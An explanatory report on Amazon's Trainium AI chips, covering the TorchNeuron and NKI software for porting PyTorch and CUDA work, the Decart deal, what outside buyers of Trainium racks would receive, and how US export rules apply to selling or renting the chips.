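A kernel is the routine that carries out an operator on the chip. Engineers write the most important kernels by hand, often to combine several operators and avoid moving data unnecessarily. Suppose the layer's result is a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns of 16-bit numbers, which takes up 134 MB. If the three operators run separately, the chip writes the matrix to HBM once, then reads and rewrites it twice. Each of these five transfers takes Trainium3 about 27 microseconds. A "fused" kernel finishes all three steps while the data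 is still in on-chip memory and writes only the final result to HBM, which saves four transfers, or about 110 microseconds. The multiplication takes at least 1,640 microseconds, so fusing the operators cuts the layer's time by about 6%. Compilers can do a fusion this simple automatically, but they often do worse than a skilled engineer on complicated operators such as attention.

A model spread over many chips also needs a communication library, which moves results between them. Nvidia and Amazon each supply their own version of every layer below PyTorch:

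| Layer | Nvidia | Trainium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device name in the PyTorch program | `cuda` | `neuron` |
| Ready-made kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN and others | Neuron's operators and the NKI Library |
| Language for custom kernels | CUDA, among others | Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI) |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | Neuron's communication library |
| Software that controls the chip | CUDA runtime and Nvidia driver | Neuron runtime and driver |

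### How CUDA ties users to Nvidia

Changing the device name is easy. Replacing Nvidia's ready-made kernels is also easy for the developer if Amazon has written an equivalent for each operator the program uses.

The CUDA kernels that companies and researchers have written themselves are harder to replace. A CUDA kernel divides its work among a GPU's threads, while Trainium works on tiles that the software moves explicitly. An engineer therefore has to redesign the kernel for Trainium rather than translate it line by line. Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA’s Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026) lists these kernels among the obstacles that still decide whether companies can switch.

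Most AI developers work on Nvidia's GPUs, so new techniques usually appear first as CUDA code, which gives other developers a reason to choose Nvidia too.

Amazon's earlier software made switching harder than necessary. For years it connected PyTorch to Trainium through a separate project, PyTorch/XLA, which collected operators into a batch and ran them only when the program reached a special marker. Developers had to add those markers throughout their code, which Chen and Patel call "a massive turnoff". Developers also had to give up PyTorch's standard tools for dividing a model among chips, so researchers used to Nvidia had to relearn how to write a training program.

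### Easy mode and hard mode

Amazon now offers two routes, which TechSpot calls "easy mode" and "hard mode". Easy mode is TorchNeuron, which runs ordinary PyTorch code on Trainium automatically, with some loss of efficiency. Hard mode is NKI, which lets developers write kernels that control the order of operations and memory use.

AWS (2025) announced TorchNeuron in December 2025 as a private beta, a test version for selected customers. The public beta followed on 20 October 2026. *What is TorchNeuron?*, AWS's guide for developers, explains that a team can combine the two routes by running most of a model through TorchNeuron and writing NKI kernels only for the slowest parts.

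#### A small job in easy mode

Suppose that a developer has a short PyTorch program that trains a language model on one GPU. Moving it with TorchNeuron would go roughly like this:

1. The developer installs TorchNeuron on a rented Trainium2 or Trainium3 machine. It does not support the first generation.
2. The developer replaces `.to("cuda")` with `.to("neuron")`. In the seven-line training loop that Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchNeuron*, gives as an example, this is the only change.
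3. The program runs in "eager" mode, which carries out each operator as soon as the program reaches it. The developer can print intermediate results and find mistakes easily. The first pass is slow because the compiler has to prepare each operator for each new size of data.
4. The developer checks for warnings. If Trainium has no version of an operator, the server's general-purpose processor runs it instead. The program still works, but moving data back and forth slows it down.
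5. The developer compares the results with those from the GPU. TorchNeuron runs 64-bit decimal numbers as 32-bit ones, for instance, so a program that needs the extra precision could give different answers.
6. For more speed, the developer turns on `torch.compile`, which compiles large parts of the model together and can combine operators. By default, compilation fails if it reaches an operation that the Neuron software can't translate.

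박 (2026), in *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개*, describes another problem with the last step. On Trainium, `torch.compile` needs data of a fixed size and has to compile the model again whenever the size changes. Text varies in length, so AWS and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and tools, recommend padding shorter inputs with blanks. If a program pads a 700-token text to 1,024 tokens, almost a third of the positions the chip processes are blank. Developers can reduce the waste by preparing several sizes, but they then have to compile the model for each one.

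Amazon's engineers ran the same training program on Trainium and on a conventional chip, and Woollacott reports that the model learned the same things at the same rate on both. This is good evidence that TorchNeuron does the arithmetic correctly. But the rate here is improvement per training step, and a step may still take longer on one chip than on the other.

#### A small job in hard mode

If the program relied on a custom CUDA kernel for attention, the developer could use PyTorch's standard attention operator, which might be slow, or look for a suitable kernel in Amazon's NKI Library. If neither is good enough, the developer would have to write one in NKI.

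The developer would begin with Neuron Explorer, Amazon's profiler, which records what each part of the chip is doing and shows where it sits idle. The kernel is a Python function that specifies which tiles to copy from HBM into SBUF (the core's working memory), which engine carries out each step, and how long the running totals stay in PSUM. NKI includes a simulator that runs on an ordinary processor, so the developer can compare the kernel's output with plain PyTorch before using a Trainium chip.

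Once the kernel gives correct results, the developer registers it as a PyTorch operator so that the rest of the program can use it. Training needs a second kernel for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model's weights. The developer then profiles the program on a real chip, changes the tile sizes or the order of the steps, and tries again.

The overall gain in speed can be modest. AWS used NKI to speed up attention modules by 50%, according to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a machine-generated summary of a conference talk. If attention takes up 30% of a model's running time, making it 1.5 times as fast shortens the whole run by 10%.

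Whether tuning software for Trainium is worth an engineer's time depends mostly on the number of chips. Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to put a lot of engineering into "the last 5% of performance". At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.05 an hour per chip, running 100,000 Trainium3 chips costs about $920 million a year, so a 5% saving is worth $46 million a year. For a company with 100 chips, the same saving is worth $46,000 a year, less than an experienced engineer's salary. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Anthropic uses only its own NKI kernels. Few other companies have enough chips to justify writing all of their own.

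### How well does the new software work?

In October 2026, Chen and Patel described the most detailed outside trial so far. They ran TorchTitan, a PyTorch library for training large models, on racks of Trainium3 chips using TorchNeuron. They liked the experience and preferred Neuron Explorer to the profilers from Nvidia and AMD. But they ran into "a couple of bugs" and found the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem".

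They expect further progress because Amazon uses up to 80,000 processor cores to test the software automatically and has hired the engineer who led Google's work on running PyTorch directly on its TPU.

TorchTitan is a favourable test, however, because Amazon has adapted it for Trainium and recommends it for training mixture-of-experts models. AWS's guide lists only three supported families of such models: DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen3. A research group with an unusual design should expect more trouble, because its model would differ more from those Amazon has tested. SemiAnalysis's engineers also work with AI accelerators for a living, so a bug they can work around might stop a less specialised team for days.

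Reactor, an AI infrastructure start-up, is closer to an ordinary customer. TechSpot reports that its engineers began moving a model to Trainium in March 2026 and had it running within a couple of months, with help from a few Amazon employees and many AI agents. Bryce Schmidtchen, a Reactor co-founder, was surprised by how quickly the software was improving and said the company now had "the playbook" for doing it again. Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware.

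A couple of months is much longer than it takes to change one line. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Reactor started seven months before TorchNeuron's public beta. Getting a model to run well also takes more work than just getting it to run. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026), Deepgram, a speech recognition company, reported gains on Trainium2 after months of tuning.

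For inference, many companies can avoid most of this work. They can use vLLM, the inference program that Trainium3 ran in SemiAnalysis's November benchmark, with an Amazon plug-in that already includes Trainium versions of popular models. AWS released a similar plug-in in November for SGLang, another inference program (AWS, 2026). A company that only wants to run GPT-OSS or Qwen3 may never have to write or modify a kernel.

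### Can AI agents do the porting?

Writing kernels, like designing circuits, suits AI coding agents because software can check the result. An agent can write a kernel, compare its output with plain PyTorch, measure its speed and try again. TechSpot reports that coding agents helped Amazon develop both easy mode and hard mode, and Chen and Patel credit them with some of the software's rapid progress. *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon's new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips* (Hundt, 2026) describes how Amazon also used agents to evaluate TorchNeuron.

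Amazon gives customers ready-made instructions, or "skills", for their own agents. A skill released in August 2026 handles the whole move of a model from Hugging Face to Amazon's version of vLLM, and another checks that the moved model behaves like the original. In October Amazon added one that plans how to divide a model among chips before the customer runs it on any hardware.

If agents get good enough at porting code, a company's CUDA kernels will no longer be a strong reason to stay with Nvidia. That would help Amazon win customers, but those customers could use the same agents to move from Trainium to Google's TPU or back to Nvidia. Nvidia also uses agents to tune its software, so the speed advantage Amazon gets from agents may not last. Agents also have far more public CUDA code than NKI code to learn from, so they are probably better at writing CUDA for now.

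### What Amazon wants from Decart

On 23 November 2026, Amazon announced a deal to buy the main technology of Decart, an Israeli start-up, and hire its researchers, engineers and three founders. Amazon did not disclose the price, but Bloomberg put it at about $7.5 billion, citing a person familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon Buys Decart's AI Chip Optimization Tech in $7.5 Billion Deal*). The deal still needs regulatory clearance.

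Decart is known for Lucy, which edits live video, and Oasis, which generates interactive virtual worlds. Amazon wants the software underlying these products, the Decart Optimization Stack (DOS), which makes models run faster and helps developers move them between Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's chips. Slashdot's *Amazon In Talks To Buy AI Startup Decart For Around $7 Billion* (2026) says DOS cuts the time needed to optimise a model for a different processor from months to weeks.

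Decart's real-time video model ran four times faster on Trainium3, according to CTech's *A two-year-old Israeli unicorn is quietly stress-testing Amazon’s AI future*, which calls the start-up one of Amazon's largest AI customers. Decart specialises in tuning models for chips, so other companies may not get the same gain on their first attempt.

At the reported prices, Amazon would pay more than 20 times as much for Decart as it paid for Annapurna. Some of the difference reflects the high price of AI talent in 2026, but the price also suggests that Amazon sees software as a serious obstacle to selling Trainium. Peddie (2026) argues in *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium* that ease of use matters more once Amazon sells the chips outside its own data centres.

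DOS could also help customers leave Trainium, since it supports rival chips. Amazon will have to decide whether to keep that support, which would make DOS more useful to buyers who are nervous about depending on Amazon.

### The case for doubt

TechSpot's account of Bloomberg's 29 November feature includes Joe Fioti, chief executive of Luminal, among the sceptics. Luminal is a start-up that makes a compiler for AI models. Fioti used to design chips at Intel, where he concluded that software was a bigger bottleneck than hardware. He said in *Luminal raises $5.3 million to build a better GPU code framework* that if developers find a chip hard to use, however good it is, "they're just not going to use it".

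By that standard, Trainium still has several weaknesses. TorchNeuron is in beta, and `torch.compile` can't yet handle data of varying sizes. Developers also have to rewrite custom CUDA kernels. Reactor got its model running on Trainium but kept most of its work on Nvidia, which suggests that porting one model does not mean a company will move the rest of its work. Developers have to check whether each new model or technique works on Trainium yet, whereas they can usually assume that it works on Nvidia.

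Fioti has a commercial interest in the argument, because Luminal stands to sell more if developers are unhappy with the software that chip companies supply. Its compiler reduces every model to 15 basic operations and searches for the fastest way to run them, according to AI Engineer's *Luminal*. Fioti isn't defending Nvidia, however. *With $23M in funding, Luminal is the latest startup* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Luminal as another challenger to CUDA.

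The sceptics' case is strongest for research, where models change constantly and a missing operator can delay an experiment. It is much weaker for a company that runs one popular open model at large scale, because the company can port the model once and spread the cost over billions of answers. Judging by the inference benchmarks, such a company could save a lot of money.

### When the customer runs the machines

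An outside buyer would have to take over the work that AWS does for companies that rent Trainium, or pay someone else to do it.

Faults would be harder to trace for a company that owns its Trainium servers than for one that rents them. If training suddenly slows down, the cause might be a chip, a cable, the driver or a badly written kernel. A renter can try another machine to see whether the problem goes away, but an owner may have few spares. In October Amazon released a public beta of Neuron Observer, which detects problems in under a second and identifies the server or chip responsible. It can send its data to Prometheus, a common open-source monitoring program, as well as to AWS's own service, so it should be adaptable to other data centres.

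Networking may need more work. For some ways of dividing a model among chips, AWS tells developers in its guide to set up the Elastic Fabric Adapter, the network hardware in AWS's servers, even when all the chips are in one machine. Another company's data centre may use different equipment. Amazon's engineers are testing Trainium with other networks, but customers will also need Trainium's communication library to run fast and reliably on them.

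Upgrades are another burden. Amazon published three main versions of Neuron between July and October 2026, and each required some customers to change their code or settings. The July version included a driver that works only with a recent version of the Neuron runtime, so customers have to upgrade both together. In October, Amazon changed the default number format in one of its matrix multiplication kernels, which alters the results without producing an error message. AWS offers its cloud customers machine images with compatible software versions already installed. A buyer with its own operating system and security rules might have to assemble and test compatible versions itself.

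Staying on an old version would avoid that work but could be expensive. Amazon says GPT-OSS-120B, a popular open model, produces up to 2.5 times as much output on the October version as on the August one. An owner who put off the upgrade could need more than twice as many chips to produce the same output.

Getting help could also take longer. Amazon's engineers can inspect a faulty machine in an AWS building, but elsewhere they would depend on remote access or the customer's logs. Buyers who want their own machines for security or national control are the least likely to grant remote access. Reactor needed a few Amazon employees to move one model, and Amazon can't lend engineers to every buyer.

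Owners also have to worry about how long Amazon will keep improving the software for their chips. The first Trainium reached customers in October 2022. TorchNeuron came out exactly four years later and did not support it. The older software stops at PyTorch 2.9, while TorchNeuron supports 2.13 and 2.14. A renter can switch to a newer chip, but an owner would be left with hardware that Jassy expects to be useful for five or six years. If Amazon treated Trainium3 the same way, new software would not support the chip from December 2029, about two years after the first planned external sales. Buyers would have good reason to ask for a written promise of software support before they order.

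## What would a buyer outside AWS receive?

The first outside buyers will probably receive complete racks of Trainium chips, already wired together and tested. Amazon has not confirmed this in its own announcements, and it has published no price, specifications or warranty.

### What Amazon has confirmed

Amazon has confirmed that it plans to sell the chips and roughly when it will start. Jassy's opening remarks on the October call could have meant a lease, but Ehsan (2026), in *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies*, quotes a clearer statement from the same call: "We believe we're going to have a very significant business selling chips externally". The firmer of the two Chinese versions of the call, in which Amazon plans to start external sales, was probably a fair translation of this sentence.

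A buyer outside AWS might receive servers or racks rather than individual chips. Jassy mentioned racks in his April letter, Diamant spoke of delivering servers, and Bloomberg's November feature described ready-to-use systems. Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026) points out that the detail about ready-to-use systems comes from Bloomberg and that Amazon had confirmed only the timing. Still, the detail fits what Amazon's executives had been saying since April.

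Ehsan notes that Amazon named no buyer, price, volume or chip generation. Amazon hasn't announced a warranty either, which matters for a machine this expensive. SemiAnalysis estimates that each chip costs Amazon $20,000 to $25,000, which puts the chips for the largest Trainium3 UltraServer at about $3 million to $3.6 million. If Amazon charged $45,000 per chip, about twice its cost, the buyer would pay about $6.5 million for them.

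### Why Amazon would sell racks

Most companies would have little use for a Trainium chip on its own. It needs a circuit board, a power supply and cooling, and its 144 GB of memory is too small to hold a leading model, so the buyer would have to connect many chips. Those connections are the hardest part to reproduce.

Each Trainium3 chip can exchange 2.56 TB of data a second with the other chips in its UltraServer. A fast network port carries 400 gigabits, or 0.05 TB, a second, so the same exchange would take about 50 times as long with one such port per chip. Copper cables can carry signals at these speeds for only a few metres, so the chips have to sit in one rack or a few neighbouring ones.

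Amazon can also test a complete rack for faults before it leaves the factory. Suppose each chip has a 99% chance of working when it arrives (an invented figure). The chance that all 144 work is then 24%, so a buyer who assembled the machine from loose chips would usually have to track down at least one fault. Selling a finished rack also makes it harder for Amazon to blame the buyer's workmanship if the machine runs slowly.

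Buyers can't start with a small purchase. Even the 64-chip UltraServer would cost about $2.9 million at $45,000 per chip. TechSpot says Amazon will ship ready-to-use systems "initially", so it could offer smaller units later.

### What AWS provides today

Amazon says cloud customers get the benefits of its hardware "by simply launching an instance". That instance depends on equipment, software and staff that a buyer outside AWS would not automatically get with a rack.

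#### Nitro cards

Nitro cards handle networking, storage and security in AWS's servers. AWS says Nitro can also update firmware, the software stored in the hardware, while the machine keeps running.

Amazon could leave the Nitro cards in the racks it sells and adapt their firmware to other companies' networks. That would preserve a design it knows well, but buyers would depend on Amazon for every security fix. Alternatively, it could fit standard network cards and let the buyer's software handle storage and security, though Amazon's engineers would have to test the whole system again. A buyer that doesn't share the machine with other customers needs fewer of Nitro's functions.

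#### Network and storage

The links and switches inside an UltraServer would presumably come with it. Data travels between UltraServers over AWS's Elastic Fabric Adapter, so a system sold outside AWS would need that or a substitute.

A buyer who runs a model on a single UltraServer needs very little outside network bandwidth. If 1,000 people each receive 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the machine sends out about 400,000 bytes a second, which a home internet connection could carry.

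Training across several UltraServers is much more demanding. As an invented example, suppose the arithmetic for one training step takes two seconds, and each machine then has to send 200 GB of results to the others. A network that delivers 400 GB a second adds half a second to the step, while one that delivers 100 GB a second adds two seconds. If the machines can't do arithmetic while they wait, the whole training run takes 60% longer on the slower network.

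The buyer also has to provide storage. AWS advertises storage that can deliver hundreds of gigabytes a second. At 100 GB a second, loading the 1,100 GB of weights in Amazon's Ergo model takes 11 seconds. Loading them from a file server that delivers 1 GB a second takes more than 18 minutes, and the wait recurs whenever the machine restarts.

#### Power and cooling

Voltgrid News notes that a sale makes the buyer responsible for rack power and cooling. Amazon has not published how much power each chip needs, including its share of the switches, fans and other parts. At a hypothetical one kilowatt per chip, a 144-chip system would draw 144 kilowatts, about as much as 14 racks in a hall that supplies 10 kilowatts to each. The hall might have enough power in total but lack the cables to deliver that much to one spot.

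A liquid-cooled system also needs a coolant distribution unit, which pumps coolant through the racks and passes the heat to the building's water supply. Amazon would have to include one or tell the buyer what to install.

#### Management software

A buyer could use Kubernetes or Slurm, free programs that many data centres already run, instead of AWS's own software to assign work to machines. The system Annapurna uses to set the chips' voltages and clock frequencies would be harder to replace. Amazon could fix those settings at the factory, give the buyer a tool to adjust them, or keep a remote connection to the machine. Fixed settings would be simplest, but nobody could then adjust a chip as it aged.

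#### Spare parts and technicians

AWS has so many chips that it can predict how many will break. If 2% fail in a year, a group of 100,000 loses five or six a day, which is enough to justify a stock of parts and a permanent repair crew. The owner of 144 chips would lose about three a year, at unpredictable times. Keeping four spares would add about 3% to the number of chips the owner has to buy, and probably more, because a technician is likely to replace a whole board.

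A buyer would also need someone to repair the hardware. In December 2025, AWS began offering to install AI equipment in customers' buildings. Larry Carvalho, a consultant at RobustCloud, doubted that AWS had enough people to do this. "You need boots on the ground to install and maintain hardware," he said in TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure*. AWS did not respond to TechTarget's questions about its capacity. Steven Dickens, an analyst at HyperFrame Research, said that Dell, Lenovo and HPE had been focusing for two years on AI systems for customers' own sites.

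### Testing outside AWS's data centres

Amazon's tests in data centres that AWS did not build, and with other makers' network equipment, should expose some of these problems before the first sale, though how much they expose depends on who runs those data centres.

EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout* (2026) says that outside operators run the test sites, which would be a harder test than if AWS ran them. AWS also rents space in buildings that other companies constructed, where its own staff can maintain the machines. A trial there would show whether Trainium works with unfamiliar power and cooling, but not whether another company's technicians can install and repair it. All the accounts appear to be based on Bloomberg's feature, so TechSpot's narrower description, that AWS did not build the sites, is safer.

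None of the reports gives the tests' location, the number of machines involved or the results so far. The most useful test for a buyer would compare the speed and number of breakdowns of the same long training run in an AWS building and an outside one, since a short demonstration would reveal little about maintenance.

### Building a sales organisation

Amazon also has to work out how to sell hardware, a job DeSantis has given Mike Clayville. Its salespeople would have to quote delivery dates, agree what counts as a working machine, and arrange spare parts in each country where Amazon has buyers.

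Outside companies already do much of the manufacturing. Lee (2026), in *AWS Trainium 3 ramp set to boost Taiwan suppliers*, reports that Taiwanese firms provide cooling, assembly and slide rails, which let a technician pull a heavy server out of its rack, for Trainium3 servers. Amazon (2026) announced in September that one Taiwanese manufacturer, Wiwynn, is expanding a plant in Texas that makes custom hardware for Amazon's infrastructure. These companies could perhaps ship racks straight to buyers, but Amazon has named no shipping partner, and repairing servers years later is a different business from assembling them.

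Amazon might limit the problem by starting with very few buyers, as Google said it would with its own AI chips. With few sites to support, Amazon could send Annapurna engineers to each one and learn what goes wrong before selling more widely.

### Renting, hosting and buying

A customer can already have Trainium chips in its own building without buying them, through a service called AI Factories that AWS launched on 2 December 2025 (AWS, 2025). The customer provides the space and electricity, and AWS installs and manages the chips, network and storage. The chips can be Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs or both. Amazon compares the result to "a private AWS Region". A region is a group of data centres that offers AWS's services in one part of the world.

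AWS Outposts, on sale since 2019, is an older and usually much smaller version of the same idea. AWS places its own racks or servers on a customer's site, mainly for general computing and storage, and manages them from the cloud.

| | Renting in AWS | AWS-run equipment on the customer's site | Outright sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns the hardware? | AWS | AWS for Outposts, and probably for AI Factories | The buyer |
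| Who provides the building and power? | AWS | The customer | The buyer |
| Who operates the hardware? | AWS | AWS | The buyer, or a contractor |
| Who arranges repairs? | AWS | AWS | The buyer, with whatever help the warranty covers |
| What does the customer pay for? | Computing time | A service contract, plus the building and power | The hardware, plus all running costs |

Amazon's public descriptions of AI Factories don't specify who owns the hardware. AWS probably owns it, since AWS operates the equipment and customers use it through the same rental service as in the cloud.

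Through AI Factories, the Saudi AI company HUMAIN is getting up to 150,000 AI chips in a purpose-built data centre. Amazon's December 2025 announcement lists Nvidia's GB300 among them but doesn't mention Trainium. The AI Factories product page also quotes Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, and Forlex, a Brazilian legal technology company, and neither mentions Trainium. AWS has therefore gained experience working in other companies' buildings, but it is unclear how much of it has involved Trainium.

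AWS says that an AI Factory can save a customer months or years over building the same thing independently. A company that bought racks outright would lose some of AWS's help, but it could choose its own software and maintenance firm and keep the machine after a contract with AWS ended. Amazon might also sell a rack and charge the owner a yearly fee to run it, which would suit a company that wanted ownership but had no specialist staff.

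### From order to first workload

Suppose that a European telecoms company wants to run an open-weight model for its business customers. Late in 2027 it orders one 144-chip Trainium3 system for $6.5 million, an invented price, and plans to use it for five years. The purchase might go like this:

1. **Checking the site.** The company asks Amazon for the system's weight, wattage, cooling needs and network connections. The plan can fail here if the floor is too weak or the local grid can't supply more power.
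2. **Signing the contract.** The two sides agree a delivery date, a warranty, a repair time and a period of software support. The company may also want the right to buy more systems, because Jassy said Amazon would review how it divides its chips "probably every year". Without that right, it could build its service around Trainium and then be unable to expand.
3. **Preparing the building.** Electricians lay new cables and plumbers fit pipes. Parameter warns that data centres taking AI Factories may need such changes for dense racks and liquid cooling. If the work finishes late, the machine sits in its crates, and each month of delay uses up about $108,000 of its five-year value.
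4. **Delivery and installation.** Technicians position the racks and connect the power, coolant and cables. A rough journey can loosen a connector or damage a board, so the contract has to say who is responsible for the machine while it is on the road.
5. **Testing.** The company runs every chip at full load for several days before it accepts the machine. Faulty chips, leaks and overloaded circuits tend to show up now. If the contract did not define a pass, the two sides may argue about whether the machine is good enough.
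6. **Connecting it.** Engineers attach the company's network and storage and set up user accounts and monitoring. The machine may work perfectly but load its model too slowly, or the company's security rules may forbid a connection that Amazon's support staff need.
7. **Running the model.** The company installs a matching set of Neuron software, loads a model that Amazon already supports and compares its answers with those from a GPU. It then adds users gradually. If the model needs an operation that Trainium lacks, the engineers face the porting work that every new Trainium user does, but on a machine that is already losing value.

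A company that rents Trainium skips the first six steps, apart from a much simpler contract.

### Could Graviton follow?

Amazon may also sell Graviton, its general-purpose processor. In June 2026 it had not said whether it would, according to eWeek's *Amazon in Talks to Sell Custom AI Chips*. By November, Bloomberg had reported that Graviton sales could follow the first Trainium systems. Xie and colleagues see a big opportunity for Graviton5, the latest version, among outside customers.

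Graviton should be easier than Trainium to move into another company's data centre. A single Graviton server can run ordinary websites and databases without the fast links that Trainium needs. More than 130,000 customers already use Graviton-based servers through AWS, as Schultz reports, so many potential buyers have software that works on the chip. They would still need a circuit board for the chip and a replacement for Nitro's networking and storage.

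A Trainium rack also needs general-purpose processors to run its operating system and send work to the accelerators. If Amazon uses Graviton for this, the first Graviton chips it sells will be inside Trainium systems.

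## Who might buy the chips instead of renting them?

Voltgrid News noted that Amazon had named no outside buyer by the end of November 2026, so any list of likely buyers is guesswork based on what different customers need. AI laboratories seem best placed to use Trainium, because some of them already program it and run enough chips to justify the effort. But in June, DeSantis explained the interest by pointing to customers outside the United States who want computing under local control.

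Any buyer also needs a model to run. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, for example, so a bank or ministry with its own machines would have to train a model or use an open-weight one. According to TechSpot, Amazon considered releasing open-weight models after asking what customers would want in several years, partly because they give customers more control over their data. Amazon released one, Ergo, on 1 December, and the owner of a Trainium rack could run it without sending Amazon any data.

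### Governments and companies that want local control

Suppose a European health ministry wants a model to summarise patient records. If it rents Trainium in an AWS data centre abroad, the records leave the country. A domestic AWS data centre would keep them in the country, but AWS's staff would still run the machines. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, US authorities with a warrant can also demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. AWS's Nitro system is supposed to keep AWS employees away from customers' data, which reduces the risk, but the ministry would have to trust Amazon's design.

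If the ministry bought the racks and put them in its own building, Amazon would have no records to hand over. The ministry would decide who enters the room and who runs the machines, and Amazon couldn't end the service by closing an account. With an AI Factory, AWS would still operate the hardware.

The ministry would still depend on Amazon if it owned the chips. It could refuse a remote connection and install updates by hand, but only Amazon could write them.

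The ministry would also remain exposed to decisions in Washington. On 19 November 2026 the US government published a rule, effective that day, requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The rule had a 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Brazilian company whose racks had not yet left the factory would have needed a licence that wasn't required when it signed the contract. Chips already in Brazil would keep running, but the company would need a licence for more, possibly including spares. The requirement also covers related software and technology, so buyers should ask whether it could affect updates.

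European calls to use less American technology, or none, could help Amazon mainly with organisations that now depend on a single American supplier. DeSantis said in June that this movement had not hurt AWS's business, but AWS's sales are a poor measure of the movement's strength while AI computing is so scarce. If a European customer left, another customer would probably take the capacity, and sales would barely change. Sales figures also leave out organisations that never considered AWS because they wanted their own machines, and Amazon might win those customers by selling chips outside its cloud.

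The best reason for government buyers not to buy Trainium is that Nvidia already sells hardware they can run themselves, with much wider software support. A national computing centre serves universities and agencies whose programs it did not write, many of which use Nvidia's CUDA software. Amazon and Nvidia are both American, so switching to Trainium would not reduce the centre's exposure to US law. Trainium makes more sense for a ministry that wants to run one well-supported open model cheaply for all its staff.

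### Would Amazon need an export licence?

Amazon could ship Trainium to most European companies without an American export licence, but it would need one to ship to a company in Saudi Arabia or Brazil. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but American export rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

#### How powerful are the chips under the rules?

US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the chip's peak speed in TFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits in each value, using whichever number format gives the highest result. The strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses these exports, set the present categories in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

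Amazon has not published an export classification for Trainium, but its specifications leave little doubt:

- **Trainium3:** 2,517 TFLOPS × 8 bits = a TPP of about 20,100.
- **Trainium4:** about 25,200 TFLOPS × 4 bits = a TPP of about 100,800, if Amazon meets its target.

Trainium3 is more than four times over the threshold and Trainium4 would be 21 times over it, so both almost certainly fall under the rules.

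#### Shipping a chip compared with renting it

Whether a chip this powerful needs an export licence depends mainly on where it is going and who controls the buyer. The requirement has long covered three groups of countries, which include China, Russia and much of the Middle East (Federal Register, 2025). Five more countries were added in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes them as having a higher than normal risk of chips being diverted elsewhere.

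An exporter needs a licence to supply a company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company is, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

Renting chips has been much less restricted than buying them. In 2009 the bureau advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over the internet, and it repeated this in 2014. Data centres could therefore give remote access to customers who would have needed a licence to receive the chips, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For example, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could rent the same one in Malaysia.

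The November rule narrows that gap. It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre abroad if the exporter knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That much computing takes about 600 Trainium3 chips, or just over four of the largest UltraServers, and would take about 120 Trainium4 chips. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

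| Customer | Licence to ship Trainium to the customer? | Licence to rent it to the customer remotely? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German company in Germany | No | No |
| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | Yes | No |
| Brazilian company in Brazil | Yes, since November 2026 | No |
| Chinese-owned company in Germany | Yes | Yes, above 12 million TPP in a data centre outside the US |
| Chinese company in China | Yes | Yes, above 12 million TPP in a data centre outside the US |

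The table leaves out sanctions and military uses, which can add further restrictions.

In the five newly added countries, the rules favour renting from AWS over buying from Amazon. Companies with an American parent don't need a licence to receive chips there if the exporter reports the shipments. AWS can therefore equip its data centre in São Paulo more easily than Amazon can sell the same racks to a Brazilian bank. Saudi Arabia has no such exception, so chips sent to the data centre that AWS and HUMAIN are building in Riyadh would need a licence whichever company owned them. ServerNews lists Nvidia's GB300 and Trainium among the chips planned for that site.

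A company that buys the chips also takes on duties that AWS handles for its renters. Suppose a German cloud company buys 1,000 Trainium3 chips without needing a licence, and a year later wants to rent 600 of them to a Chinese carmaker's local subsidiary. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers such changes of use after delivery, so the German company would have to get a licence first. It would need to know who ultimately owns its customers, including any that rent through an intermediary.

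#### Could Amazon sell Trainium in China?

Trainium3 is just inside the limits for a more lenient review. In January 2026 the bureau began to judge licence applications case by case, rather than presume refusal, for certain chips shipped from the United States to China. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Trainium3's figures are about 20,100 and 4,900.

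The other conditions would be harder to meet. The exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay any order from an American customer, which Amazon could hardly do while Trainium3 is largely sold out. The chip also had to be commercially available in the United States by 15 January 2026. AWS was renting out Trainium3 by then, but nobody could buy it, and the rule doesn't specify whether renting is enough. Trainium4 would exceed both technical limits, so the bureau would presumably refuse it.

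Congress may block Amazon from selling Trainium chips to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. If it became law that month, the ban would last until at least mid-2028, well after Amazon plans to start selling its chips. The ban would probably cover Trainium4 and might cover Trainium3.

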